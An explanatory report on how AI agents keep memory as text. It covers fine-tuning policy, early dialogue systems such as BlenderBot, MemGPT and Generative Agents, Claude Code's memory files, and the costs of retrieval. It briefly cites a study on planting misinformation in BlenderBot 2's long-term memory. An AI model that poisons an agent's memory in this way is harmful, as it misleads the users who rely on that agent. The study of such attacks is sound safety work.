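In an email to developers quoted in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* (Sawers, 2026), OpenAI said it sees fewer uses for fine-tuning because newer models are much better at following instructions and approaches based on prompts "are now cheaper and faster". One customer in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* wondered whether the company was trying to save money. A developer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, pointed out that customers could by then use example-based training only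 on versions of GPT-4.1. Because OpenAI had not extended the service to its newer models, low demand may partly reflect the age of the models on offer.

OpenAI originally said that customers could keep using their fine-tuned models until it retired the base models. In October 2026, OpenAI set 14 January 2027 as the shutdown date for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the smaller versions of both, along with all fine-tuned versions of them. A customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 in the first days of January will have the resulting model for less than two weeks, unless OpenAI agrees to provide dedicated capacity.

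Other companies have kept fine-tuning available for longer. In May 2026 Sawers reported that businesses could still fine-tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock, both cloud services. Microsoft extended fine-tuning of GPT-4o on its own platform until at least the end of September 2026 and plans to keep fine-tuned versions running until 31 March 2027. Mistral, a French AI company, tells developers to try prompting first because it is faster and easy to update, but also says fine-tuning works "significantly better".

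Some firms are training more than before. Sawers quotes Laurie Voss of the software company Arize, who sees a split between a small group of companies with their own machine-learning teams, such as the makers of the coding tools Cursor and Devin, and everyone else. Voss says the small group runs continuous reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, in production, while everyone else leaves the model unchanged and works on the prompts, tools and tests around it. The small group's training improves a product as a whole, and Voss's description does not suggest that it gives individual users their own weights.

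Developers were building agents with written notes years before 2026, so the wind-down cannot have caused the move to text memory. If OpenAI's account is right, better use of prompts reduced the demand for changing weights and so contributed to the wind-down. But the wind-down does make it harder to keep memory in weights, because new companies can no longer use the self-serve platform to store their users' information in the weights of an OpenAI model.

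### Agents on models with open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users of these open-weight models can insert vectors, save a key-value cache to their own disk, or train an adapter every night, none of which OpenAI's interface allows. If closed access were the main reason for text memory, agents built on open-weight models should mostly store something other than text.

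Some experiments use other forms of memory. *Memorilla* (2026) connects a trained memory module to versions of Qwen3, Alibaba's open-weight model, and leaves the model's own weights frozen. In one comparison, it did better on every main measure than LoRA adapters trained on the same examples without access to the documents, though two of the differences were within the noise. *NextMem* and the per-user adapters of Fang and colleagues also require access to the model's internals. Closed access limits outside developers, who can't easily try such designs on the strongest closed models.

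Yet many working agents on open-weight models keep their memory in text. OpenAI's Codex program, for example, can use an open-weight model running on the user's own computer. It still sends the model only text, although the user could in principle access every number in the network.

Convenience explains some of this. Many people who use open-weight models rent them from hosting companies, which batch their customers' requests and offer much the same text interface as OpenAI. Those who run a model themselves also have reasons not to change its weights. Couch (2026), in *You probably don't want to fine-tune*, points out that changing all of a small model's weights for one task makes it more likely to lose general abilities, and that each such change produces a whole new model to download. An adapter is easier to store and remove, but it still needs training. A note works immediately, and usually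 still works if the user switches models.

The comparison between open and closed models is confounded because developers formed their habits on GPT-3 and its closed successors, and the makers of open-weight models trained them to work with the same kinds of prompts and tools. If all the leading models had been open since 2020, trained or latent memory might have received more engineering work and be more common today. The popularity of text among open-weight users therefore shows that restricted access isn't the only cause, but not how much it contributed.

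The AI companies' own products are stronger evidence. Anthropic controls Claude's weights and the servers that run it, so it has the access needed to store vectors or train an adapter for each customer. Yet Claude Code and Anthropic's hosted memory service both store text. Lack of access can't explain that choice, though the cost of serving and updating separate weights may have influenced it.

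## The first dialogue systems and agents with written memory, 2021 to 2023

The text memory in products such as Claude Code developed between 2021 and 2023. It first appeared in chatbots, whose makers trained specialized networks to write short notes and retrieve them. General language models then became able to do both tasks by following written instructions, and the best-known agents of 2023 worked without the specialized training.

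### Chatbots with a 128-token limit

In 2020 two leading chatbots, Google's Meena and Facebook's BlenderBot, could process only 128 tokens of conversation at a time, roughly the last hundred words. Researchers had trained and tested such systems on chats of 2 to 15 turns, so it was unclear how they would perform when a person came back the next day. In *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) tested this and tried to build a better system. Weston had also worked on the 2014 memory networks.

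The researchers first needed conversations that continued over time, so they paid crowdworkers to play characters who chatted in several sessions of up to 14 messages, and to pretend that hours or days had passed between sessions. A different person could play a character in the next session, so other workers condensed each session into short lines about the two speakers to bring newcomers up to date. The dataset, Multi-Session Chat, includes 1,001 five-session conversations for validation and testing. These average about 66 messages and 1,614 tokens, more than twelve times BlenderBot's token limit.

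Researchers already had a way to handle text too long for a model's input. In retrieval-augmented generation, which Patrick Lewis and colleagues published in 2020, the program uses embeddings to find the few passages in a document collection that best match a question, and passes them to the network that generates the answer. Training adjusts retrieval and generation together, so the system learns to fetch text that improves its answers. The method resembles a memory network with a much larger store, but the documents exist before the first question, so the program doesn't have to write anything to the store.

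Xu and colleagues added a summarizer that processed the conversation after each message and produced either a line to store or nothing. They trained it on the crowdworkers' lines. The workers had written nothing for 42% of messages, but a summarizer trained on all their examples wrote nothing for 62%, so the researchers left out most of the empty examples. A retriever then picked stored summaries, and a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot generated the reply. The researchers had extended BlenderBot's input to 1,024 tokens and fine-tuned it on the new conversations. They expected summaries to work better than raw messages because the retriever would have less text to search and the generator would have less to work out.

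To compare kinds of history, they measured how well the model predicted what the human speakers had written. Their measure was perplexity,

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i)\right)$$

where $p(x_i)$ is the probability the model gave to the $i$-th token. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better. In these validation results, the program put the history straight into the input without retrieval:

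| History in the model's input | Opening of session 2 | All of session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.96 | 9.46 |
| Dialogue | 7.55 | 9.18 |
| Summaries written by the model | 7.44 | 9.11 |
| Summaries written by people | 6.98 | 9.04 |

History helped most with the opening message, when speakers tend to return to something from the previous session. The model's summaries were only slightly more useful than the dialogue. The human summaries did clearly better, but crowdworkers had used them as their main reference when writing session 2, so the summaries were bound to predict it well.

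In the human evaluation, crowdworkers chatted with each system as if it were their fifth session. They rated the original BlenderBot 3.14 out of 5 for engagement. The version fine-tuned on the new conversations, with 1,024 tokens of dialogue as its only memory, scored 3.47, and three versions with summaries and retrieval scored between 3.62 and 3.68. More than half of the improvement therefore came without the written summaries. The summaries had a clearer effect on what the chatbot talked about. Raters found that 14.5% of the original BlenderBot's messages picked up a topic from earlier sessions, compared with 22.5% for the fine-tuned version and between 26.4% and 33.8% for the versions with summaries.

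Anyone could have read these notes, but the summarizer and the reply generator both needed training on them, as did the retriever in some versions. A developer who wanted a similar memory for programming work would probably have had to pay for new conversations and summaries.

### BlenderBot 2

Facebook put the design into BlenderBot 2.0, a chatbot that anyone could download. Facebook AI Research's announcement, *Blender Bot 2.0* (16 July 2021), describes it as the first chatbot that could both build a long-term memory and search the internet. *There is no rose without a thorn* (2022), which analyzes the chatbot's weaknesses, explains that a summarizer condensed the conversation and stored the result unless the memory already contained it. *Those Aren't Your Memories, They're Somebody Else's* (2023), which is about planting misinformation in that memory, explains that the chatbot read a note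 by encoding its text with the language model and joining the result to the encoded conversation. InfoQ's *Facebook Open-Sources BlenderBot 2.0 Chatbot* (2021) reports that human evaluators found a 55% improvement over the first BlenderBot in the use of previous conversations.

The next version made more of the steps explicit. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) lists separate modules for writing a memory, deciding whether the current message needs one, and choosing which memory to use. The model generates the chosen memory as text, and the program adds it to the input with special tokens in front.

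### The same parts, run by prompts

By 2023 a developer could build much the same components by describing each job to a general model. The chatbot in *Prompted LLMs as Chatbot Modules for Long Open-domain Conversation* (2023) has a summarizer that extracts important information every few turns, a memory processor that condenses the best-matching notes into one, and a generator that writes the reply. Each is a language model with a prompt, and the generator's instruction can be as simple as "Give a friendly response to the user." Such instructions replaced the thousands of examples that Xu and colleagues had collected. The developers still had to experiment, because with some models the instruction worked better after the dialogue than before it.

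### Generative Agents, step by step

In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-3.5 Turbo to run 25 characters in a simulated town for two days of game time. Each character starts with a paragraph about its job and relationships, which the program splits into separate memories. From then on, the program adds to a memory stream, a list of records in English, each with the times it was created and last retrieved.

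Most records are observations. The game server sends the program what is in a character's range of vision, and the program stores each observation as a sentence such as "The refrigerator is empty". The program also asks the model to rate the importance of each new record from 1, for mundane events such as brushing one's teeth, to 10, for events such as a break-up. The model rated cleaning up a room 2 and asking a crush out on a date 8.

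The stream soon becomes too long for the prompt. Park and colleagues tried summarizing all of one character's experiences, but the answers this produced were vague. Instead, the program gives every record a score for the current situation:

$$\text{score} = \alpha_{1}\,\text{recency} + \alpha_{2}\,\text{importance} + \alpha_{3}\,\text{relevance}$$

Recency is $0.995^h$, where $h$ is the number of game hours since the program last retrieved the record. Relevance is the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the record and the situation. The program rescales each of the three quantities so that the lowest value in the stream becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. All three weights $\alpha$ are 1. The program then fits as many of the top-scoring records as it can into the prompt.

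Suppose a character called Maria has only three records, and somebody asks her about Valentine's Day at the cafe. The highest and lowest importance scores are the ones given above, and the other inputs are invented. Arrows show the rescaling.

| Record | Hours | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maria cleaned up her room | 1 | 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.10 → 0 | 1.0 |
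| Isabella told Maria about a Valentine's Day party | 20 | 0.905 → 0 | 5 → 0.5 | 0.80 → 1 | 1.5 |
| Maria asked Klaus out on a date | 10 | 0.951 → 0.51 | 8 → 1 | 0.50 → 0.57 | 2.1 |

The record about the date ranks first, although the question was about the party. If the prompt had room for only one record, the model would not receive the right one. This is partly because rescaling stretches a difference in recency of less than a tenth over the whole range from 0 to 1. With hundreds of records and room for many of them, the record about the party would be more likely to reach the prompt.

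When a researcher asked Tom, a character in the simulation, about the party, the program found a record of his plan to discuss the election there but missed the record of him hearing about the party. Tom replied that he wasn't sure there was a party, but that he needed to talk to Isabella about the election while he was there.

The last step, reflection, produces condensed notes. When the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times a day, the program gives the model the 100 latest records and asks for three high-level questions it could answer from them. The program searches the stream with each question, then asks the model for five insights, each with the numbers of the records that support it. It stores these insights in the stream with pointers to the evidence, so later reflections can build on earlier ones. Without reflections, a character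 called Klaus said he would like to spend an hour with the neighbour he passed most often. Once the stream included reflections, he chose Maria, who shared his interest in research.

To test the parts of the design, Park and colleagues interviewed the characters at the end of the two days with different kinds of memory switched off. One hundred people ranked the answers by how believable they were, and the researchers converted the rankings into ratings on a scale like the one used for chess players:

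| Memory available for the answer | Rating |
|---|---|
| Observations, plans and reflections | 29.89 |
| Observations and plans | 26.88 |
| Observations only | 25.64 |
| Answers written by crowdworkers in the character's role | 22.95 |
| None of these | 21.21 |

Every difference was statistically significant except the one between the crowdworkers and the characters without memory. The raters judged believability, which is easier to achieve than accuracy. Characters with full memory still added details that were in no record. For example, one said that a neighbour named Adam Smith had written *The Wealth of Nations*.

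Because the characters' memories were stored as text, the researchers could check whether the characters had made up what they claimed to know. By the end, 13 of the 25 characters said they knew about the party, and the researchers found where each of the 12 guests had heard about it in conversation. Only five of the guests turned up. Simulating the two game days took several days and cost thousands of dollars in model use.

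Nobody trained any part of this system for its task, although Park and colleagues suggested fine-tuning the scoring functions in future work. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko, 2026) says that most retrieval-based memories still use the scoring rule.

### Lessons from failed attempts

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) used written memory to improve an agent's next attempt at a task. After each attempt, an evaluator judged the result. The evaluator was a simple rule, a set of tests or another call to a language model, depending on the task. If the attempt failed, the model received a record of it and any earlier lessons, then wrote down what had gone wrong and what to do differently. The program put that text into the prompt for the next attempt.

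In one household text game, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, picked up a mug from desk 1, then went to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. The written lesson was that the lamp was on desk 1 and the next attempt should start there. The second attempt succeeded in three actions.

Across 134 such games, the agent completed 130 within 12 rounds of attempts. An agent that restarted without writing lessons stopped improving after the sixth or seventh round. These results come from repeated tries at the same game, where knowing the location of the lamp is most of the solution. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent memory, classifies this memory as tied to specific tasks.

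Shinn and colleagues also tested whether a written lesson adds anything to the raw record. On questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, accuracy rose 8 percentage points more when the model saw a lesson along with its previous attempt than when it saw the attempt alone. On 50 hard programming problems in Rust, GPT-4 solved 60% without help and 68% when it could write tests, run them and write lessons from the results. With lessons but no tests, it solved only 52%, because it could not tell which programs were already correct and made harmful edits. The method also failed on a simulated shopping site, where the lessons were unhelpful and the researchers gave up after four rounds.

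Some later agents rewrite old lessons, but this program only drops the oldest when it reaches a limit of one to three. Sheverev and colleagues say the limit is so low because more lessons would give contradictory advice, while *Reflexion* itself says the prompt had to fit in the context window. Context windows have since grown, but a new implementation described in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still keeps at most three lessons.

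### Programs as memories

In *Voyager* (2023), Wang, Xie and colleagues stored working code. Their agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and craft tools. GPT-4 proposes a task and writes a program for it, and the game returns the results and any error messages. GPT-4 can revise the program for up to four rounds. When a separate GPT-4 call judges that the task is complete, the agent saves the program in a skill library with a description written by GPT-3.5.

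For each new task, GPT-3.5 drafts a general plan, and the surrounding software searches the library with an embedding of the plan and the latest feedback from the game. The five skills with the closest descriptions go into GPT-4's prompt. The program GPT-4 writes can call these skills, so complex skills build on simple ones. Wang and colleagues trained nothing and used GPT-4 as a black box, so they did not need access to its weights.

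Agents made wooden and stone tools about as quickly without the library as with it, within about ten rounds of prompting. Iron tools took an average of 21 rounds with the library and 29 without it. Only the agent with the library made diamond tools, and it did so in just one of three runs. Other parts of the system probably mattered more. Replacing GPT-4's sequence of tasks with a random one cut the number of different items found by 93%, and removing the check on whether tasks were completed cut it by 73%.

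The library was more useful when the agent started in a new world with an empty inventory. The agent solved four unfamiliar tasks in 18 to 21 rounds on average, compared with 26 to 36 for a version without stored skills. Wang and colleagues also gave the library to AutoGPT, another agent program running on GPT-4. Without the library, AutoGPT had solved none of the four tasks in three attempts at each, but with it, AutoGPT solved three of them at least once. Code written through one program was therefore of some use to another, although both used the same model to interpret it.

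### A profile of the user, and forgetting

*MemoryBank* (Zhong, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a companion chatbot, SiliconFriend, that stores every conversation with its date. At intervals, the program prompts the model to summarize each day's events and to describe the user's personality and emotions that day. It then prompts the model to merge the daily texts into one overall summary and one overall profile. When the user writes a message, an embedding search finds related pieces of old conversations and summaries. The program puts these in the prompt and always adds the overall summary and profile.

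An optional rule makes the program forget. It takes its form from Hermann Ebbinghaus's nineteenth-century research on human memory:

$$R = e^{-t/S}$$

$R$ is the share of a memory that remains, $t$ is the time since the program stored or last recalled it, and $S$ is its strength. $S$ starts at 1, and each recall adds 1 to $S$ and resets $t$ to 0. If $t$ is in days, a memory that has never been recalled falls to 0.14 after two days, and one that has been recalled once falls to 0.37 two days after the recall. Zhong and colleagues call the rule exploratory and highly simplified. They designed it to make a companion seem more natural, and it would be a poor choice for a fact such as a project's Python version.

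Two of the three versions ran on open-weight models and were fine-tuned with LoRA adapters on 38,000 psychological conversations to make their replies more empathetic. The memory worked without this training, and the third version used ChatGPT unmodified.

The main test used 194 questions about ten days of simulated conversations with 15 invented users. In English, the version based on BELLE, an open-weight model, retrieved the right memory for 81% of questions but scored 0.48 out of 1 for answer correctness. The ChatGPT version retrieved the right memory for 76% and scored 0.72. The weaker model therefore often had the right text and still answered badly. The test did not include a version without memory, so it can't show how much the memory helped. The scores also don't isolate the effect of forgetting.

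### Memory management by function call

In all these systems, a fixed procedure determined when to search and what to put in the prompt. *MemGPT* (Packer, Wooders et al., 2023) let the model make many of those decisions. Its design borrows from operating systems, which make a computer's memory seem larger than it is by moving data between fast memory and disk.

MemGPT divides the context window into three parts. The first contains fixed instructions that explain the memory system and list the functions the model can call. The second is a small block of text for key facts, which the model can edit only through those functions. The third is a queue of recent messages that starts with a summary of older ones. MemGPT also keeps two stores outside the window, a database of all past messages and another for documents and other text.

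The GPT-4 of 2023, for example, had a window of 8,192 tokens. When the prompt passes a threshold such as 70% of the window, or about 5,700 tokens, the program inserts a warning that it will soon remove messages. The model can respond with function calls that copy important facts into the editable block or the document store. If the window fills up, the program removes perhaps half of its contents and updates the summary. The removed messages stay in the database, where the model can find them with a search call. The program returns results in pages so that one search can't fill the window, and the model can trigger another run immediately to fetch the next page or try another query.

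Packer and colleagues tested this on Multi-Session Chat. To each chat they added a sixth session with a single question about an earlier session. Another model wrote the question so that it could not be answered from the characters' descriptions. GPT-4 answered 32.1% of the questions correctly when its prompt contained a summary of the first five sessions, and 92.5% with MemGPT, which could search the full record.

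This large difference is between a summary and a searchable transcript. The average conversation was about 1,600 tokens and would have fit into GPT-4's window several times over, but the comparison did not include GPT-4 with the whole transcript in its prompt. The result is therefore good evidence that summaries lose details people later ask about, but weaker evidence that the model needed to manage its own memory.

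A second test supports that part of the design more strongly. The model had to look up a code in a list of 140 pairs, then look up the value it found, and so on. GPT-4 alone scored zero once a question needed three further lookups, while MemGPT with GPT-4 handled up to four without trouble. In searches of Wikipedia, though, the model often stopped paging through the results before it reached the right document. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes a related risk called "memory blindness", in which a fact is in the outer store but the context window may contain no sign that it exists.

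MemGPT later became a product called Letta. Sheverev and colleagues see MemGPT's central principle, that an agent manages its own memory, in the memory files of current coding agents.

### Where the training went

The systems divided the work between the program and the model in different ways:

| System | Who writes | What it stores | Who chooses what to read | Parts trained for the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
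| Multi-Session Chat model | Summarizer | Summary lines | Retriever | Summarizer, reply generator and, in some versions, retriever |
| Generative Agents | Program records events; model writes reflections and plans | Dated sentences with importance scores | Scoring formula | None |
| Reflexion | Model | One to three lessons | Program inserts all of them | None |
| Voyager | Model | Code with descriptions | Embedding search | None |
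| MemoryBank | Program records dialogue; model writes summaries and profile | Dialogue, summaries, profile | Embedding search, plus fixed entries | Adapters for empathy in two versions |
| MemGPT | Program records messages; model writes key facts | Messages, facts, documents | Mostly the model | None |

The designers of the 2023 systems could skip the training because the companies behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had already trained those models to follow instructions, summarize and write code. The same designs helped weaker models much less. Reflexion did not help StarChat-beta, a small open-weight model, which solved 26% of a set of Python problems with or without it. MemGPT did worse with GPT-3.5, which was less reliable at calling functions, and Voyager found 5.7 times as many different items when GPT-4 wrote its code as when GPT-3.5 did. A provider could pay for general training once and spread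 the cost over all its customers, whereas the training data for Xu and colleagues' summarizer served only one kind of chatbot.

None of the five 2023 agent systems was compared with a memory component trained for the same job. Their experiments show that written instructions were enough to make text memory work, but not whether a trained summarizer or retriever would have worked better with the same models.

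## How an agent writes, stores and reads text memory today

The 2023 systems each had their own format for records and their own rule for finding them. Many agents now keep a folder of text files instead, which the model reads and edits with the same tools it uses for code. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* describes agent memory as a loop of writing, managing and reading. This loop is easy to follow in Claude Code, because its memory files are on the user's computer and Anthropic documents what the program does with them.

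### Who writes the files

Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory in Claude Code. People write CLAUDE.md files, which contain instructions such as build commands and coding conventions. The model writes what Anthropic calls auto memory, which contains preferences, corrections and facts about the project from earlier sessions. A company, a user and a project can each have a CLAUDE.md file, and Claude Code joins those that apply, with the most general first. It can also read AGENTS.md, a similar file that other coding agents use.

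When the user mentions on Monday that the test suite must run on Python 3.12, no fixed rule determines whether the agent saves this, so the model has to judge whether it would be useful in a future conversation. Anthropic's list of what Claude leaves out includes anything the model can work out from the code and anything already in CLAUDE.md. If a configuration file in the project gave the version number, the agent would probably save nothing. A requirement that exists only in the conversation is a good candidate for saving, and the user can also ask Claude to remember it.

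### From Monday's remark to Thursday's prompt

To save the fact, the model makes a tool call that creates a file in the project's memory folder. Each file contains one memory, and this one might look like this:

```
---
type: project
modified: 2026-11-30T14:05:00Z
---
The test suite must run on Python 3.12.
```

The four types are `user` for the user's role and preferences, `feedback` for corrections, `project` for ongoing work and decisions, and `reference` for where to find information elsewhere. Claude Code itself adds the time of the last change so that the user and the model can see how old the fact is. In a second edit, the model adds a line to the index file MEMORY.md, for example "Python version: tests must run on 3.12".

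After the user closes the session, Claude Code keeps memory files until the user or the model deletes them. It deletes old session transcripts after a set period, so a condensed note can outlast the transcript it came from. The memory files stay on the computer where they were written, so the user won't find them on another one.

On Thursday Claude Code loads the start of MEMORY.md into the new session's prompt, up to 200 lines or 25 KB, whichever comes first. 25 KB is roughly 6,000 tokens at about four bytes per token, which allows about 125 characters per line in a 200-line index. The program does not load the individual memory files. When the user asks for an automatic test run, the model can get the Python version from the index. If the index line had been only "Python version for tests", the model would have needed another tool call to load the memory file.

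If the index grows past the limit, Claude Code still saves it but returns an error with an instruction for the model to shorten it. Until then, new sessions load only the part within the limit. A memory whose index line is past the limit still has its own file, but nothing in the prompt shows that it exists. MemGPT's outer stores had the same weakness.

The limit does not apply to CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads in full unless the file is larger than 4 MiB. A file of that size would be about a million tokens, the size of current models' largest context windows. Anthropic recommends keeping the file under 200 lines, because Claude follows shorter files more consistently.

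Other agents also load some files in full and only summaries of others. The agent in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) keeps general knowledge in one file and past events in another, both in Markdown, which is plain text with simple marks for headings and lists. After each reset, its prompt includes all of the general knowledge but only a one-line summary of each event.

### A note in the prompt is not a rule

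According to Anthropic, Claude treats both kinds of memory as "context, not enforced configuration". The program delivers CLAUDE.md to the model as a user message. The model follows it less reliably when the instructions are vague or contradict each other. If two files give different Python versions, the model may pick one arbitrarily.

A user who wants to rule out an action has to put a check in the program around the model. One option is a hook, a command that Claude Code runs at a fixed point, such as before each tool call. A hook could reject any test command that uses the wrong Python version.

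Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Memorix*, measured how often agents obey such files. They wrote nine tasks, each of which depended on one rule, and ran each task four times for each way of delivering the rules. With the rules in CLAUDE.md, Claude Code obeyed eight of the nine in all four runs. The ninth task tested whether an agent would respect a rule marked as having the highest priority, and no program did so in any run. Given the same rules in three programs, a DeepSeek model obeyed the one about writing tests first in two of four runs in opencode and pi, but in none in aider. Four runs are too few for precise rates, but they show that the same text can have different effects in different programs.

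### Three ways of reading, and what they cost

A program can put the whole store into every prompt, as Claude Code does with CLAUDE.md. It can use embeddings to find the notes closest to the user's request and insert only those. Or it can leave the search to the model, which lists folders, looks for words with commands such as `grep`, and opens the files that seem useful. Claude Code's auto memory puts an index in every prompt and also uses this kind of search.

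To compare the costs, suppose a store has 150 notes of 200 tokens each, or 30,000 tokens. The agent needs one note at the start of a new session, for a task that takes 40 calls to the model. In *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, Park, Yu and colleagues (2026) list the prices they paid for Claude Opus 5.5 through Amazon's cloud service. A million tokens cost $5.50 to cache, $0.22 each time a later call reads them from the cache, and $22 when the model generates them. The program sends the whole context with every call, so each token loaded at the start is billed once for caching and 39 times for reading.

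The table assumes that the embedding search returns five notes and that file search takes two calls. The first call is a `grep` command that returns 600 tokens, the figure in the sample session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, and the second opens the right note. For each call, the model also has to read the rest of the prompt again, which might be 15,000 tokens at the start of a session. The index has one 25-token line per note.

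| Way of reading | Tokens added to the prompt | Extra calls | Cost over the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole store always loaded | 30,000 | 0 | 42 cents |
| Embedding search | 1,000 | 0 | 1.4 cents |
| File search without an index | 800 | 2 | 2.0 cents |
| File search with an index always loaded | 4,550 | 2 | 7.5 cents |

Most of the cost in the last row comes from the index, because every call includes it even when the task needs no memory. Searching gets more expensive later in a session, because each extra call rereads a longer context. At 100,000 tokens, that rereading costs over two cents per call. Park and colleagues found that in the longest real sessions they studied, reading existing context made up 73% of the total cost.

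Loading every note uses many tokens, but it can't leave out the one that matters. Embedding search uses few tokens as long as it finds the right note. A request to "set up an automatic test run" doesn't mention Python, so the note about Python 3.12 might not be among the five closest. Zhang and colleagues tested three retrieval systems on related programming tasks that needed the same shared memory. The best system delivered 79% of that memory to all the related tasks at the first attempt, and the other two delivered 63% and 58%. Depending on the system, between 8% and 27% of the tasks needed at least one more round of retrieval.

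A model that runs its own searches can try "python", then "version", then look at the file names. Because `grep` matches characters rather than meanings, a search for "interpreter" would miss a note that only mentions "Python 3.12".

Zhang and colleagues argue that a project's tasks mostly need the same material, so a program could select it once and reuse it. Their system, which does this, solved 64.6% of a set of coding tasks, compared with 59.6% for the best system that retrieved memory separately for each task and 44.4% for an agent without memory.

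### Why files suit language models

A common explanation for the success of files is that models already know how to use them. Their training text is full of code, manuals and shell commands, and developers train them further on programming tasks that require searching folders and editing files. According to *memory for coding agents*, coding agents have had more training in searching a directory and opening the interesting file than in any other behaviour. Models would then need no new ability to use memory stored in files. Piskala (2026), in *From "Everything is a File" to "Files Are All You Need"*, also compares this approach with Unix, the 1970s operating system that gave programs the same few operations for disks, terminals and other devices. An agent that can list, read, write and search files likewise doesn't need a separate tool for each kind of information.

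Consistent with this explanation, Park and colleagues found that recent models did about as well on 100 programming and command-line tasks with a single tool for running shell commands, and no general instructions, as they did inside Claude Code or Codex. This shows how well the models handle a shell, but the tasks didn't test long-term memory.

In *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II*, Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation more directly. They built five environments: online shopping, software repair, machine-learning research, office work and website design. When the context nears its limit, the program clears it and leaves only the path of a file where the model has saved the state of its work. The model loses anything it has not written to a file. The files last for only one task, so this memory spans context resets rather than weeks.

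The researchers compared three ways for a model to save information: writing ordinary files through a shell, calling six special memory tools, and following a set procedure for compressing its context. For each, they measured surprisal, the average of $-\ln p$ over the tokens of an action, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token. Low surprisal means the model was already likely to produce the action. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small open-weight model, surprisal with files was a fifth of surprisal with the compression procedure. For the larger Qwen3.8-27B, it was a third. Before any special training, the small model used 21.6% of its actions for memory with files, 7.8% with the memory tools and 5.9% with compression.

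They then trained the small model with the larger one as its teacher. The small model worked on the tasks, and for each token $x$ it produced, the training signal was

$$\ln q(x) - \ln p(x)$$

where $q$ is the teacher's probability for that token and $p$ is the small model's. If the teacher gives a token 0.6 and the small model gives it 0.3, the signal is +0.69 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it only 0.1, the signal is −1.1 and training makes it less likely. This teaches nothing about actions that the small model never tries. One competing method, which makes the model rewrite its memory at every step, scored zero in all five environments until the researchers first trained the model on examples of the procedure.

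With files, training raised the small model's average success rate from 45.3% to 64.6%. The same training with the memory tools or the compression procedure ended 16 to 17 points lower, so almost all the improvement depended on using files. Familiarity is a plausible reason, but the three methods also differ in other ways. A shell, for example, lets the model search, rearrange and run what it has saved, which may help even if the commands are unfamiliar.

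The results also show that a model needs more than familiarity with the commands. The untrained model already knew them, yet training improved it by 19 points. When the researchers removed the training signal from the words the model wrote into its memory files, most of the gain disappeared. Removing it from the same number of randomly chosen tokens left the success rate at 63.3%. The model mainly had to learn what to write down. The trained model also scored 6.9 points higher on each of two outside tests of programming and command-line work. Luo and colleagues trained models of only 4 and 9 billion weights, and the much larger models in commercial agents may have less to learn.

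### What an orderly folder is worth

Agents spend much of their time looking for files. In the benchmark runs of Park and colleagues, listing folders and searching files took about 43% of agents' turns and 28% of the cost. To test the effect of layout, the researchers arranged one large document collection in four ways, with all the files in one folder or in a tree ten levels deep, and with descriptive or random file names. Agents made 3 to 6 searches per task in the single folder with descriptive names, and 7 to 16 in the deep tree with random ones. Across all the layouts and models, searching took 57% to 89% of turns. Of the folder listings, 42% duplicated one from another session. The agents were searching general documents rather than their own notes, but a large memory folder poses the same problem.

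An agent could reduce this work by keeping its files organized. *Filesystem-Based Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) examined whether agents can do this and whether it helps. In its design, a management agent puts incoming information into a tree of Markdown files and reorganizes them. A search agent answers questions from the tree and cites its sources. An execution agent carries out tasks, and the system turns records of its work into written skills in the same store. The researchers varied the models in these roles, the tools, the amount of material and the form of the store. They compared organized trees with unedited records and with a system that retrieves short chunks of text.

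With large amounts of material, organization roughly halved the effort of finding information but did not improve any agent's answers. No form of store gave the best answers in every test. As the store grew, it became less organized under every management model except the strongest. Changing the set of tools affected the store's structure as much as changing the model did. An untidy store was still better than none, because accumulated memory helped with every model and early memories stayed useful.

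In *Librarian Agents*, Singh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result by rearranging finished stores. They trained a model to read a collection of documents and write a folder of summary files, with links to the source documents, before anyone had asked a question. Another model then used the folder to answer questions. Across 49 collections and 435 questions, they compared each folder with two altered versions, one with all the files on one level and one that kept the folder structure but had files moved to places where they didn't belong.

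| Arrangement of the same files | Correct answers (%) | Tokens spent on navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55.9 ± 2.6 | 3,635 |
| Flattened | 57.7 ± 2.8 | 5,497 |
| Shuffled | 51.7 ± 2.9 | 3,612 |

Without folders, the answering model read about 50% more but answered at least as well. With misplaced files, it read no more than before and got fewer answers right, perhaps because it stopped looking after checking the folder where the information should have been. The four-point drop is not much larger than the margins of error, so the evidence that bad filing harms answers is weaker than the evidence that folders save tokens.

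The contents of the files mattered far more than their arrangement. In a separate run on nearly the same questions, the answering model got 64% right with files from the trained builder and 24% with files from the same builder before training. The untrained builder left about three files per collection, and the trained one left 42. When the summaries lacked a detail, the answering model could sometimes find it by following a link to the original document. Building a folder took 179,000 tokens on average, which makes sense only if people will ask about the collection many times. The documents in this study never changed, but an agent's memory does, and Singh and colleagues regard keeping such a folder up to date as an open problem.

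*Can LLM Agents Organize Their Own Memory?* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. Its agents arrange their memory into documents by topic, backed by the original evidence. It reports good results on three question-answering tests about past conversations, in some cases with fewer tokens. These results are for the whole system, so they don't contradict the finding that arrangement alone adds little. The program checks that each reference in a document points to something that exists, but it can't check that the document is accurate.

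### When a memory makes the answer worse

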